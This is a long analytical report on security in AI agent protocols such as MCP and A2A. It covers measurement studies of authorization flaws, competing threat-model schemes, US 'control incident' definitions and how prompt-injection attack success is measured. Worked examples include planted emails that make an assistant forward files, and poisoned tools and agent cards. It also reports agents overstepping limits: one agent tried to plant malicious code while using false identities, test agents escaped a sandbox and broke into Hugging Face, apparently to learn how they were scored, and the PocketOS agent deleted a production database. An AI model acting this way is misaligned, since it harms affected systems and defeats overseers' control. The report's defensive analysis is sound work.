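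A rich authorization request replaces a broad scope with a detailed description of the permitted action. The employee would approve a payment of $480 to a named caterer, whereas an ordinary scope might permit any payment. The payment tool could then reject a $5,000 payment without inferring anyone's intentions. However, every service would need to describe its actions in a form that other services can process, and there is no common vocabulary for everything agents do.

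Together, these mechanisms would give the payment tool most of what it needs to enforce the employee's limit. But the standards on which MCP bases its authorization rules include neither token exchange nor rich authorization requests. Developers can add them, but they can't assume that another company's agent will be able to process the result. An Internet-Draft published through the IETF proposes agent cards that an agent can prove are its own, combined with token exchange for the agents it calls.

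### What neither protocol decides

Neither protocol has a way to check whether a permitted action is what the user wanted. Dissanayaka explains that OAuth records consent once, while the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways the user did not foresee. In the calendar example, the employee approved adding entries because she wanted to arrange a tasting. If a planted instruction makes the assistant fill next week with false appointments, the calendar server will accept them all.

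At an event that the Agentic AI Foundation wrote up, a speaker named Tejas also complained that the access control system "does not flag anything" when the agent has the required permission. Dissanayaka proposed that an agent working in the background should send a notification to the user's phone before a sensitive action. This would involve a person in the decision again, but it would also bring back the consent fatigue that NIST warns about.

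The protocols leave several related decisions to developers and deployers:

- **Trustworthiness:** Neither protocol determines whether a properly identified agent or server is honest. Ghumare notes that A2A also has no standard registry in which to look agents up.
- **Meaning:** An A2A card lists an agent's skills in ordinary words and tags, so the calling agent's model or its developer has to judge whether they match the task.
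- **Untrusted text:** A valid token does not show that the text a tool returns is free of planted instructions.
- **Records across the chain:** Each layer keeps its own logs. An investigator who wanted to trace the $5,000 payment would have to match the assistant's records with those of the purchasing agent and the payment tool, and the employee's name might appear only in the first.

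## How implementations of the protocols differ in practice

Researchers have begun to measure what developers do with the choices that MCP and A2A leave open. The most detailed study so far, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026), found that about two in five remote MCP servers let anyone use their tools. The researchers also tested the logins of 119 servers that had one and found at least one security flaw in every server.

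### How the survey found its servers

An MCP server can run at almost any internet address, and no single list covers them all. Zhou and colleagues therefore searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected devices and services, for traces of MCP, such as the names of its standard messages. They found 28,715 possible servers. A script then sent each one the message that opens an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked 100 of these at random and found one that was not an MCP server.

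Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) had no authentication, meaning they offered their tools to any client without requiring a credential. Another 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29%) used a fixed token or key, which works like a password that the user copies into the client.

Open access may do no harm if the tools only provide public data. The researchers inspected a random sample of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations that did not seem to hold anything sensitive. One, however, was a company's customer database. The company meant it for internal use, but anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The researchers don't say how many open servers they inspected, so the rate of such exposures can't be calculated.

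The percentage also counts internet addresses rather than companies, so a company that ran ten copies of an open server could count ten times. When Zhou and colleagues later examined 1,118 of the servers more closely, they discarded 387 as redundant, for example because they were copies of the same service.

For these reasons, the 40.55% figure is better evidence of how often developers use the freedom MCP gives them to leave out a login than of how much private data strangers can reach, which it measures poorly. Developers put tools online without a login at thousands of addresses, and at least one company did so by mistake.

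### Testing the logins of 119 servers

To automate their tests, the researchers looked for OAuth servers that advertised automatic registration, the older method by which an unknown client signs itself up. They found 1,118. They dropped the 387 redundant servers, 32 that turned out to need no login, and 7 that completed the process without any action by the user. They could not test another 573, of which 316 had strict company access controls, 207 failed to connect or run properly, and 50 did not actually offer automatic registration. That left 119 servers.

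The researchers connected to each server with an ordinary client, the Copilot assistant in a code editor, using their own accounts. Their software recorded the traffic and grouped the messages by login. It could detect some flaws from the messages alone. To test for others, it changed one detail of a request and checked whether the server still accepted it. People inspected the approval pages. The software raised 379 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 325 of them by hand.

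| Category (servers affected) | Flaw | Servers out of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic registration (115) | Lets an unknown client register any reply address | 114 |
| | Accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |
| Login through another service (18) | Uses PKCE for the first login but not the second | 12 |
| | Does not protect routing details passed between the two logins | 7 |
| Clients on users' own devices (102) | Lets a client skip or weaken PKCE | 81 |
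| | Does not show the user where the reply will go | 72 |
| Common OAuth mistakes (34) | Accepts a reply address that differs from the registered one | 28 |
| | Accepts a one-time code more than once | 6 |
| | Lacks an unpredictable value linking the reply to the request | 3 |

The flaw counts add up to 335, ten more than the total Zhou and colleagues report, so at least one of their figures must be slightly wrong.

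The most common flaw is that a server lets anyone register any address to receive the one-time code sent after a user logs in. An attacker can register their own address, trick a user into approving the login, and use the code to get into the user's account. Thirty-nine servers had flaws in at least three of the four categories. The researchers confirmed each weakness and tried complete attacks only in controlled environments, and did not take over any real user's account.

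The disclosures led to nine CVE identifiers, which are entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Seven, CVE-2026-26384 to CVE-2026-26390, concern the registration of reply addresses. CVE-2025-69898 covers a document service that accepted altered reply addresses and did not require PKCE. The ninth, CVE-2025-61510, covers the open customer database, which was not one of the 119 servers.

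The results for the 119 servers don't show that every MCP server with a login has a flaw. The researchers chose these servers because they offered automatic registration and could be tested, so the high rate of registration flaws is weak evidence about servers that don't offer it. Leaving out the 316 servers with strict access controls probably also removed some of the best-protected ones.

OAuth flaws are common outside MCP too. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study, OAuch, in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one threat unaddressed. Attempts to weaken PKCE worked against 43% of the providers that supported it, compared with 68% of the 119 MCP servers. The samples differ too much for a precise comparison, but "at least one flaw" is clearly an easy criterion to meet.

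Even if every untested server handled registration safely, the 114 that did not would still make up about a tenth of the 1,118 that advertised it, so the choice of which servers to test can't fully explain the results. Asking whether a server uses OAuth also tells a buyer little about its security, because all 119 tested servers used it.

### Other measurements

*Exposed by Design* reports four scans that Padilla (2026), an independent researcher, ran in July 2026. He searched eleven sources, including package registries and public records of website certificates, and confirmed 640 live MCP servers. He ran security tests on 414 of them and found 68 vulnerabilities to report to the servers' makers. One server, for example, passed a user's search text straight to its database as part of a command.

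Padilla found that 91.8% of the 414 servers lacked OAuth. Many of these used fixed tokens or keys instead, although some of the tokens were predictable or even empty. In the one scan for which he counted servers that needed no credential at all, he found 106 out of 464, or 23%. His method probably made OAuth look rarer than it is, because he left out of the deeper tests any server that answered his first message with an authentication error. A server with OAuth normally responds that way to a client without credentials.

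Padilla also found that the 640 servers advertised 687 tools for running commands on the server's computer, with no credential required. A stranger could use such a tool to take control of the machine. He identified these tools largely from their names and descriptions, so the number is an estimate.

Of the 464 servers Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 had disappeared three days later. He sees this as a sign that developers put servers online without a security review, but says it could also reflect test versions and laptops that went offline. Either way, a server may disappear soon after someone reports on its security.

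Neither survey covers servers that run on a user's own computer. Outsiders can't reach these servers, which Padilla thinks may be the majority, but researchers can study their source code. According to Zhou and colleagues, Hasan and colleagues analysed 1,899 open-source MCP servers and found tool poisoning, in which a tool carries hidden instructions for the model, in 5.5% of them. Li and Gao examined 67,057 entries in MCP registries and found that a substantial share were at risk of hijacking. Padilla points out that neither team contacted live servers, so their results can't show how the owners had configured them.

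There is less evidence about A2A. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, checked 36.1 million internet domains for agent cards and found only 310 valid ones. Two people read each card and agreed on a label for 96.8% of them before discussing the rest. They ended up with 282 benign cards, 27 suspicious ones and one malicious one. The malicious card belonged to a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein and included the claim that Einstein "should be the top recommendation". This was an attempt to influence which agent another agent would choose, though it is closer to aggressive advertising than to theft.

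These labels describe the text of the cards, not what the agents do. The researchers also don't report how many cards were signed or required a login. Those figures would be useful because, as *A2ABreak* (2026) explains, a client's only basis for trusting an A2A agent is a card that the agent's owner wrote and may not have signed.

### Why implementations differ

One explanation for the differences is that many of MCP's rules are optional. Yang, Bai and Lu (2026), in *Compatibility at a Cost*, counted 275 rules in the mid-2025 specification. Only 59 were unconditional MUSTs, while 78 were MUSTs that applied in certain situations and 138 used weaker words.

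The researchers then examined MCP's ten official software kits, which are code libraries for building clients and servers, each for a different programming language. A program picked out the code relevant to each rule, and a language model judged whether the kit implemented that rule. This process flagged about 1,270 omissions. People checked a sample and found that 14% of the omissions had been flagged by mistake, rising to 35% for the Python kit.

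A server that changes its tools SHOULD notify the client. The TypeScript kit sent this notification, but the Python kit did not. A malicious server could therefore change a tool's description without alerting the client, and the new text would go into the model's prompt.

Yang and colleagues found that the kits lacked about 47% of the unconditional requirements and 46% of the other rules, so the strength of a rule made almost no difference. These counts don't clearly support their conclusion that optional rules are the main cause of the omissions. The omissions varied much more by kit, from 29% of the rules in the Go kit to nearly three quarters in the PHP kit. The Python kit also failed to check that a token came from the right authorization server before sending it, although the specification made this a MUST.

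Not every omission is dangerous. The researchers' software labelled 1,265 of them exploitable, but the researchers reported only 26 to the maintainers of MCP and its kits, who acknowledged 20. Optional rules also matter more for deployed servers than for kits, because requiring a login is itself optional.

Default settings probably explain many of the open servers. Padilla notes that MCP's designers first expected servers to run on the user's own computer, where the operating system provides some protection, and added web connections later. He says that the usual starter command creates a web server without a login, and that popular hosting services will give that server a public address without requiring a login. He compares this to Elasticsearch and Redis, two data storage products that once accepted connections from anyone by default. His explanation is plausible, but he did not compare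 servers built with different defaults.

The specification has also changed quickly. A developer who built a remote server to MCP's first version had no login rules to follow. Zhou and colleagues suspect that many developers implemented just enough of the later rules to make their products work together, but their evidence is indirect because they don't break down their results by revision. Older revisions do seem to remain in use. The example in StudioMeyer's *MCP Protocol Conformance* (2026), a guide to an independent testing tool, checks servers against the June 2025 revision.

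MCP servers also have to deal with clients they have never encountered. In ordinary OAuth, a developer usually registers an application by hand with each service it will use. This would be impractical for every combination of agent and tool, so many servers let clients register themselves. The most common flaw the survey found comes from servers allowing this without restricting the reply address. MCP has deprecated self-registration, but servers can still use it.

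Many MCP servers also depend on login systems that are older than the protocol. Of the 119 servers, 81 sent users to another service, such as the one that held their files, for a second login. MCP's rules do not apply to that service. Twelve servers used PKCE for the first login but not for the second. In these cases the MCP server itself sent the weaker request, so the older systems are not the only cause of the weakness.

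Nobody has to pass a test before putting an MCP server online. The official test suite for MCP software development kits (SDKs) only became available on 23 January 2026, according to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiering System*. In *SDKs Tiering System*, Harper and Weinberger (2025) had proposed rating the SDKs because users had no standard way to know which ones supported features such as OAuth.

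### Two firms, one specification

Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, each run a calendar service that AI office assistants can use through MCP. Both services require a login and meet every applicable requirement marked "MUST" in the protocol's July 2026 revision.

| Choice | What MCP requires | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long a token lasts | SHOULD be short-lived, with no set limit | 10 minutes | 30 days |
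| What a token allows | The firm decides what each permission covers | Separate permissions to read, add and delete | One permission for everything |
| Name of the authorization server in its reply | SHOULD include it | Included | Left out |
| Approval page for a client on the user's own computer | MUST show where the reply will go, SHOULD add a warning | Shows both | Shows only the address |

Birch made these choices because its customers complained about frequent logins, and because the login system it bought years ago can't divide permissions or add its name to replies. The word SHOULD allows these exceptions if Birch has considered the consequences.

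Suppose a thief copies an employee's token from her laptop. If the token is from Alder and she had approved only adding entries, the thief has up to ten minutes to add false appointments to her calendar. If the token is from Birch, the thief has a month to read her appointments and can delete them all. Both firms can tell customers that they conform to MCP, and both would pass a test that covered only its MUST requirements.

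### Remedies and the evidence for them

MCP's maintainers now use conformance tests to rate the protocol's software development kits (SDKs). According to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers*, an SDK must pass all applicable tests to be in Tier 1 and 80% to be in Tier 2, while Tier 3 has no minimum. Tier 1 SDKs must support new features before a protocol revision comes out, Tier 2 SDKs have six months, and Tier 3 SDKs have no deadline. An SDK can lose its tier if tests keep failing for four weeks.

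This should reduce the large differences between kits that Yang and colleagues found. Their work may also contribute directly, since the maintainers invited them to add tests to the suite. But the score excludes pending, skipped and disputed tests, and a developer can still use a Tier 1 kit to build a server that doesn't require a login.

The maintainers also require tests for most protocol changes before they become final. However, Model Context Protocol's *Conformance Tests Required for Final SEPs* exempts security-hardening recommendations that don't affect the messages a product exchanges. A recommendation to show a warning on an approval page would probably fall under this exemption. Anyone can run the test suite on their own server and report a score, but doing so is optional.

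Carleton claims in *One Spec, Ten SDKs, Zero Excuses* that conformance testing prevents whole categories of bugs and improves security by simulating attacks. He leads the testing work, so he knows it well but is not neutral. Model Context Protocol's guide to an early version of the test suite, *MCP Conformance Test Framework*, warned that the suite was unstable and still a work in progress. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Padilla compared servers built with high-scoring kits to those built with low-scoring ones, which would be a good way to find out whether the ratings make deployed servers safer.

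Registries, which are catalogues of available servers, could help buyers before they connect. Padilla recommends that registries show whether each server requires a login, and that hosting services warn developers who are about to publish an open command tool. These proposals are sensible, but he has not tested them. A registry listing alone offers little reassurance about a server's security, since he used several MCP registries to look for the servers in his survey.

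A gateway is a checkpoint that a company puts in front of its servers to apply the same rules to every request. It can add a login to a server whose developer left it out. In the May 2026 survey, strict company access controls stopped the researchers from testing 316 servers, and they would probably have hindered an anonymous attacker too. This offers some indirect support for gateways. But it doesn't show that the servers behind those controls were secure, and an employee's hijacked assistant may already have access to them.

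A checkpoint could also inspect an A2A agent's card before the assistant's model reads it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built a filter that combines fixed rules with a language model judge, and they tested nine models as the judge. On the 310 real cards, GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 that were suspicious or malicious and wrongly flagged 5% of the benign cards. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but wrongly flagged 46% of the benign cards, so it would be hard to use without a person checking its decisions.

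The models differed even more on 260 artificial cards that the researchers created to represent ten kinds of attack. GPT-5.5 caught 92.3%, while Mistral Nemo, a much smaller model, caught 25.8%. Two companies could install the same filter with different models and get very different protection. The researchers measured whether the filter recognised bad cards, not whether those cards would have fooled a working agent. They left attackers who change their cards over time to future research.

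## How threat models for agents differ

Two companies can follow the same protocol and still plan for different risks. One may worry that a stranger will plant instructions in an email, while the other worries that its own agent will delete customer records without any attack. They will write different security requirements, and each will find gaps in the other's.

Several organisations have published schemes to help security teams work out what could go wrong. Three well-known ones are OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, MITRE ATLAS and the Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO, and CAISI's January 2026 request for comment contains a shorter one. All four cover prompt injection, but they group the dangers differently, and not all of them include harm that involves no attacker.

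### Risks, techniques, layers and causes

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit best known for its top-ten list of weaknesses in web applications. In December 2025, it released a list of ten risks for agents: goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, poisoning of memory and context, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents.

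Most of these entries involve an attacker, such as a stranger who plants text or a supplier who tampers with a tool. Some can also occur without an attacker. An agent may misuse a tool because its instructions were ambiguous, or a fault may spread from one agent to the next. The list doesn't grade attackers by their knowledge or access. Its entries also overlap. An email that makes an office assistant forward a file could count as goal hijacking, tool misuse or both, so two teams sorting the same incidents could easily get different totals.

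The research organisation MITRE maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a catalogue of attack techniques grouped by what the attacker wants at each stage, such as gaining access or getting data out. An analyst would record the hostile email as an indirect prompt injection followed by the removal of data through an agent's tool call. Defenders can then look for a way to block or detect each step. Because every technique in ATLAS is something an adversary does, the catalogue does not cover damage that an agent causes by itself.

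Lists like these record what could happen, not necessarily what anyone has demonstrated. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) warns that a threat can appear in a survey or a practitioners' framework without anyone having systematically tried it on a working agent.

MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in February 2025, starts by dividing an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. A team describes its system layer by layer, lists the threats to each layer, and then looks for threats that cross between layers. The analysis can include accidents as well as attacks. MAESTRO offers sample threats but no required set, so the result depends heavily on who does the analysis.

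Chu makes a good case for sorting attacks by layer. A list of attack types might use "adversarial inputs" for both a mathematical attack on the way a model represents text and a poisoned document in an agent's long-term memory. Developers would deal with the first in the model and the second in the software that manages the memory, so they can't tell from the label where to put a defence. Chu also argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. That may be true, but many attacks cross layers. A malicious email, for example, can reach an assistant as data and do its harm through a tool, where a simple check on the destination address could stop it.

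Chu's scheme also has seven layers, but they differ from MAESTRO's. The third layer is agent frameworks in MAESTRO and memory in Chu's scheme, so two engineers who both report "a layer 3 problem" may be talking about different parts of the system.

CAISI sorted risks by cause into three groups. The first is hostile data, which includes poisoned training data and indirect prompt injection. The second is models with deliberately placed backdoors. The third is uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. CAISI's example is "specification gaming", in which a model satisfies the wording of its goal in a way that nobody wanted. The groups overlap a little, because an attacker can use poisoned training data to create a backdoor.

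CAISI's request for comment deliberately excluded chatbots that do not act autonomously and the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks. It also set aside risks that agents share with other software, such as flaws in login systems, to concentrate on those that come from having a model inside. These exclusions make sense for a request for comment, which has to limit its questions, but the three groups of risks it does cover would be an incomplete threat model for a company.

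Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic summary of an article in the security publication BleepingComputer, describes a leak at OpenCode, which makes a programming agent. The company told some users of its hosted service that their access keys for outside AI providers had leaked. It said that 1.4% of users were affected and that the first leak occurred on 17 October. Some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in a single night. The case probably belongs to none of CAISI's groups, because a thief who has such a key doesn't need to fool a model, but the customers would surely call it a failure of agent security.

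| Scheme | Unit it counts | Who causes the harm | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Risk | Usually an attacker, sometimes nobody | The attacker's access and knowledge |
| MITRE ATLAS | Technique | Always an adversary | Harm with no adversary |
| MAESTRO | Layer of the system | Whoever the team identifies | A fixed set of threats that every team must consider |
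| CAISI's three groups | Cause | An attacker, whoever placed a backdoor, or nobody | Flaws shared with other software, and deliberate misuse of agents |

### When the agent is the source of the harm

Security specialists have traditionally treated a computer system as something to protect. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a May presentation by a NIST computer scientist, listed several roles that AI could have in an incident. The one that matched the working definition NIST shared with CISA was victim or target.

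A British test in July 2026 did not fit that definition well, because nobody had hijacked the agents. They were working on the task they had been given. According to Eurasia Review, the UK's AI Security Institute gave advanced agents a cybersecurity exercise and found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to see what the agents could do, so the results don't show how often products on sale would act this way.

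AI systems were causing harm without an attacker before today's agents existed. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, presented a 2021 analysis of 169 AI incidents, most of which involved no attacker. The analysis is weak evidence of how often an AI office assistant will do damage by itself, because it covers older systems and counts discrimination and user error as unintentional failures.

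US agencies named this kind of event a control incident on 16 October. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) restricts the term to "uninstructed" actions that break the operator's explicit or implicit limits. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it.

Under this definition, identical actions can belong to different categories. If a planted email makes a purchasing agent send $5,000 to a stranger, the payment isn't a control incident, because an adversary directed it. It probably is one if the agent sends the money because a deposit looked like the quickest way to finish its task. According to the National Law Review, the agencies treat actions produced by prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model as instructed, and control incidents can also occur outside computing, as when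 an agent operates machinery in an unauthorised way.

The definition doesn't require damage, so the failed attempt to get malicious code into the open-source project would probably count. The agencies have a separate term, "control near-miss", for an event that fell short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

### Why injected actions don't count

The definition of a control incident excludes prompt injection, even though it is the attack that worries most people who work on agent security. The National Law Review explains the exclusion by noting that a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, as legally defined, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. On this reading, the agencies want to know when an agent departs from its mandate on its own, rather than because an attacker gave it instructions.

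Keeping the two apart is also useful in practice because they require different responses. After a prompt injection, the company has to find the planted text, block the route by which it arrived and check who else received it. After a control incident, the fault may lie in the model or in how developers trained it. The October practices recommend checking whether similar agents have failed in the same way. For incidents during training, they also recommend recovering in a way that does not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect next time. These measures would not help much against an outsider who sends hostile emails.

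The agencies were also writing mainly for organisations that train and test very capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA describing the main concern as "cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards or other high-risk, non-public systems". A laboratory testing such an agent has good reason to worry about what it will do unprompted, while a company using an ordinary office assistant probably faces more risk from its incoming mail.

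### What an investigator knows at first

An investigator usually has to start with the result. Suppose a company discovers that its AI office assistant sent a salary file to an unknown address three days earlier. The mail log records a valid token and a permitted action, but not why the assistant sent the file.

BeyondTrust, an identity security company that sponsored the BleepingComputer article, objects to the agencies' distinction on these grounds. According to Lebanon24, the company's expert argues that the agent's intent is often unknown at the time of an incident, when an investigator has only an identity, a set of permissions and a record of actions. The volume of records makes the investigation harder. Over four weeks, BeyondTrust counted about 1.28 million commands that programming agents requested in response to about 132,000 prompts, or nearly ten commands per prompt. The company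 gains if customers see every incident as an identity problem, but its point about the evidence is hard to dispute.

Even a long investigation may not settle why an agent acted. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a cybersecurity evaluation that was supposed to keep them offline and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lebanon24, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the agents were looking for solutions to problems they had failed to solve. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. This was a control incident under either explanation, because no outsider directed the agents. But if investigators could not tell whether an agent had followed a planted instruction or acted on its own initiative, they could not classify the incident.

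Lost evidence could also bias how investigators classify incidents. If an agent reads an instruction on a web page and the attacker then removes it, the investigator may find no sign of an attacker and conclude that there wasn't one. A company that keeps poor records would then report too many control incidents and too few attacks. The agent's supplier might prefer the opposite error, since an attack by a stranger is less embarrassing than a model that exceeds its limits.

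The October practices would reduce this problem for organisations that follow them. According to the National Law Review, they call for tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs from which an investigator can reconstruct an agent's tool calls and reasoning, and for records of actions that the controls rejected. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them, because a model from the same family may share the blind spots of the agent under investigation. An agent's own account of its reasons is poor evidence. Eurasia Review warns that a fluent explanation cannot replace tool logs, network records and the accounts of the people affected.

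Responders can do much of the early work before they know the cause. The practices recommend shutting down the affected activity, pausing similar agents and revoking any credentials the agent accessed, all of which would also make sense after a prompt injection. The company could record the cause as unknown and update the entry later. The cause matters more when responders have to decide what to repair and which guidance to follow. MeriTalk describes a NIST plan for separate guidance on cybersecurity incidents and unintended actions. If NIST goes ahead, responders will need a way to handle cases that could be either.

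The category also depends on whose system is being considered. The break-in at Hugging Face was a control incident for OpenAI, but for Hugging Face it was an ordinary intrusion, except that the intruder was software. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave such victims dangerously exposed. This is partly unfair, because under the practices, operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised and share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. But these duties fall on the operator, so the practices would give little help to a victim that has not yet learned that an AI agent was responsible.

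### Two cases in five schemes

Applying each scheme to the same events makes the differences easier to see. In the case with an attacker, an employee asks her AI office assistant to summarise the week's mail. One message contains a planted instruction to forward a confidential file to an outside address, and the assistant does so.

In the PocketOS deletion of 2026, the case without an attacker, an agent on a routine task erased the company's production database and its backups. IT Brew treats the damage as inadvertent and mentions no attacker. The chief executive claimed that the agent could bypass guardrails because it had blanket permission to delete without a user's confirmation. IT Brew does not say what the agent's instructions prohibited, although that matters for the classification.

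| Scheme | Assistant forwards a file after reading a planted message | PocketOS agent deletes the database |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 | Goal hijacking that leads to tool misuse | Tool misuse and abuse of privilege |
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, then removal of data through a tool call | Outside the scheme, because there was no adversary |
| MAESTRO | Mainly agent frameworks, where the hostile text and the tool call meet | Agent frameworks, and the deployment layer where permissions and backups are set up |
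| CAISI's three groups | Hostile data | An uncompromised model whose behaviour threatens availability |
| NIST, NSA and CISA's control incident | No, because an adversary directed the action | Probably, if the deletion broke an explicit or implicit limit |

One event can fit several categories in OWASP or MAESTRO, so another analyst might choose different entries for them. The entries for ATLAS and the control incident leave less room for choice, and they are nearly opposite. A company that planned only from ATLAS would have no particular reason to prepare for what happened at PocketOS, while one that planned only for control incidents would overlook the planted message.

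The control incident entry for PocketOS is uncertain because the chief executive's explanation can be read in two ways. If the agent bypassed guardrails, it broke an existing limit, but if it had blanket permission to delete, the operator had arguably set no limit on deletions. The word "implicit" probably covers the incident even in the second case, since few companies would consider losing their main database part of a routine task. However, the agencies wrote chiefly about training and evaluation, and PocketOS was using its agent in ordinary business.

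CAISI's groups fit the same case more easily, because they don't depend on whether the agent broke a rule. But they focus on the model's behaviour, and the blanket permission would also have been dangerous if given to a careless employee or a faulty script. It is therefore partly one of the ordinary software risks that CAISI set aside. Someone who wanted to prevent a repeat might well start by changing that permission rather than the model.

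The two cases have different causes, but requiring human approval before the agent sent a file outside the company or deleted a production database could have helped in both. Such a rule applies regardless of why the agent requested the action. A filter for planted instructions would not have helped at PocketOS, where there were none. Requirements on what an agent may do are therefore easier to agree on across threat models than requirements on what it must detect.

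### One threat model or a common way to state several

A single threat model for every agent seems unlikely to work. In its request, CAISI acknowledged that not every threat applies to every agent, and it asked how threats vary with a model's capability, its tools, and where and how it runs. A threat model for an agent that controls machinery has to cover physical accidents, which are irrelevant to a calendar assistant. A threat model broad enough for both would create pointless work for one of them, and one limited to the threats that all agents share would contain little.

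A shared threat model for one kind of product is more realistic than one for all agents. Nearly every AI office assistant reads mail from strangers, has an employee's permissions and can send data out. Makers of these assistants could reasonably agree to assume an attacker who can send any text but cannot see the system. They could also include the possibility that the assistant exceeds its task without being attacked. They might still disagree about whether to include a dishonest tool supplier, who is harder to defend against, but a customer could follow a disagreement about one entry.

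For everything else, a common format may be a better goal. After reviewing 66 studies, Baek and colleagues propose describing each threat with four linked labels: the part of the system affected, the trust boundary involved, the security property violated, and the kind of agent architecture the threat has been tested on. Each label can have several values. For the forwarded file, the labels might be the agent's reasoning and mail tool, the boundary between the agent and outside content, confidentiality, and a single agent.

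This format does not force a threat into one category. Hostile text from a tool can affect an agent's reasoning, persist in its memory and later cause an unauthorised action. Baek and colleagues' labels can record all of those effects together, but not the order of events. For PocketOS, the labels could include the deletion tool and the loss of availability, but none of the four records whether an attacker was present. The format would need entries for the cause, with "unknown" as a permitted answer, and for any attacker's access and knowledge.

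The time an attack takes, which Chu also records, would be another useful entry. A defence that works within one session could miss an instruction stored in the assistant's memory for a later one.

Another option is to translate between the existing schemes, and Chu maps OWASP and ATLAS to the paper's layers. Such mappings depend on judgement. Chu alone assigned 116 papers to layer and time categories, and didn't measure whether a second person would have made the same choices. If specialists can't reliably put the same threat in the same category, a translation table will reproduce their disagreements.

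Incident records could use a similar format. Eurasia Review proposes a short record of the agent's original assignment and tools, what it did beyond that assignment, how people detected and contained it, the effects on others, and the conditions for restarting. The record would separate observed behaviour from theories about what the agent intended. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop also wanted common formats and consistent terms. With such a record, PocketOS and the company with the leaked file could describe what happened before anyone decided whether it was an attack.

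A standard format for threat models would not make vendors assume a realistic attacker. The maker of an office assistant could assume a stranger who sends only clumsy, well-known prompt injections, and then truthfully claim that the product withstands the attacks in its threat model. But the maker would have to state that weak assumption in the same place as its competitors state theirs, where a buyer could find it.

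## Why security test results cannot be compared

Two makers of AI office assistants could adopt the same threat model and still publish test results that a buyer couldn't compare. Suppose both assume that a stranger can send the assistant any email but cannot see its answers. Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker's goal is reached. To measure it, they have to decide how capable the attacker is, how many tries the attacker gets, what counts as reaching the goal and which tools the assistant has. Any of these decisions can change the score more than a real difference between the products would.

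### What counts as a success

Suppose a tester sends an assistant 100 emails that each contain an instruction to forward the employee's messages to a stranger. A filter stops 40 of the emails and passes the other 60 to the model. The model writes that it will comply in 30 cases but requests the forwarding tool in only 12. The harness blocks 7 of those requests, and the other 5 send messages outside the company. The attack success rate is 60%, 30%, 12% or 5%, depending on which event the tester counts as a success.

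These numbers are invented, but researchers do use definitions that differ this much. In *AttackEval* (2026), an attack succeeds if it gets past the filter, whatever the model does next. Baek and colleagues found that "success" can also mean producing prohibited text, choosing a malicious tool, disclosing information or changing an outside system. They recommend separating attacks that change the model's response, those that change the agent's plan or actions, and those that cause a verified unauthorised change in the outside world. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and concluded that the field lacks universally comparable measures beyond attack success rate. Baek and colleagues' findings suggest that attack success rate is not universally comparable either.

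The definition of a successful attack may explain a nearly tenfold gap between two results in the same paper. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Perplexity, presents a benchmark of 38,675 web pages with planted instructions, mostly copied from live websites. In one experiment, models attempted a task on an attacked page, and another model judged whether they had followed the planted instruction. Claude Sonnet 5 followed it on at least 19.7% of pages. In another experiment, agents worked in a sandbox, and a fixed check determined whether the attacker's goal had been met. The original instructions succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 2.1% of those tasks. The two experiments also used different samples and set-ups, so the definition of success may not account for the whole gap. Still, someone could truthfully quote either figure as Sonnet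 5's result on BrowseSafe++.

A tester also needs to know how often the outcome counted as a successful attack would happen without one. *LongPIBench* (2026) includes a test in which an agent reviews a research paper that may contain a planted instruction. For one model trained to resist such instructions, the measured success rate was 15% when there was no attack.

### Attackers who adapt

CAISI showed in January 2025 how much a new attack can change a score. It tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, where the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. It then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks for that model, using some of the office tasks and keeping others for the test. On the test tasks, the best new attack succeeded against the same model 81% of the time.

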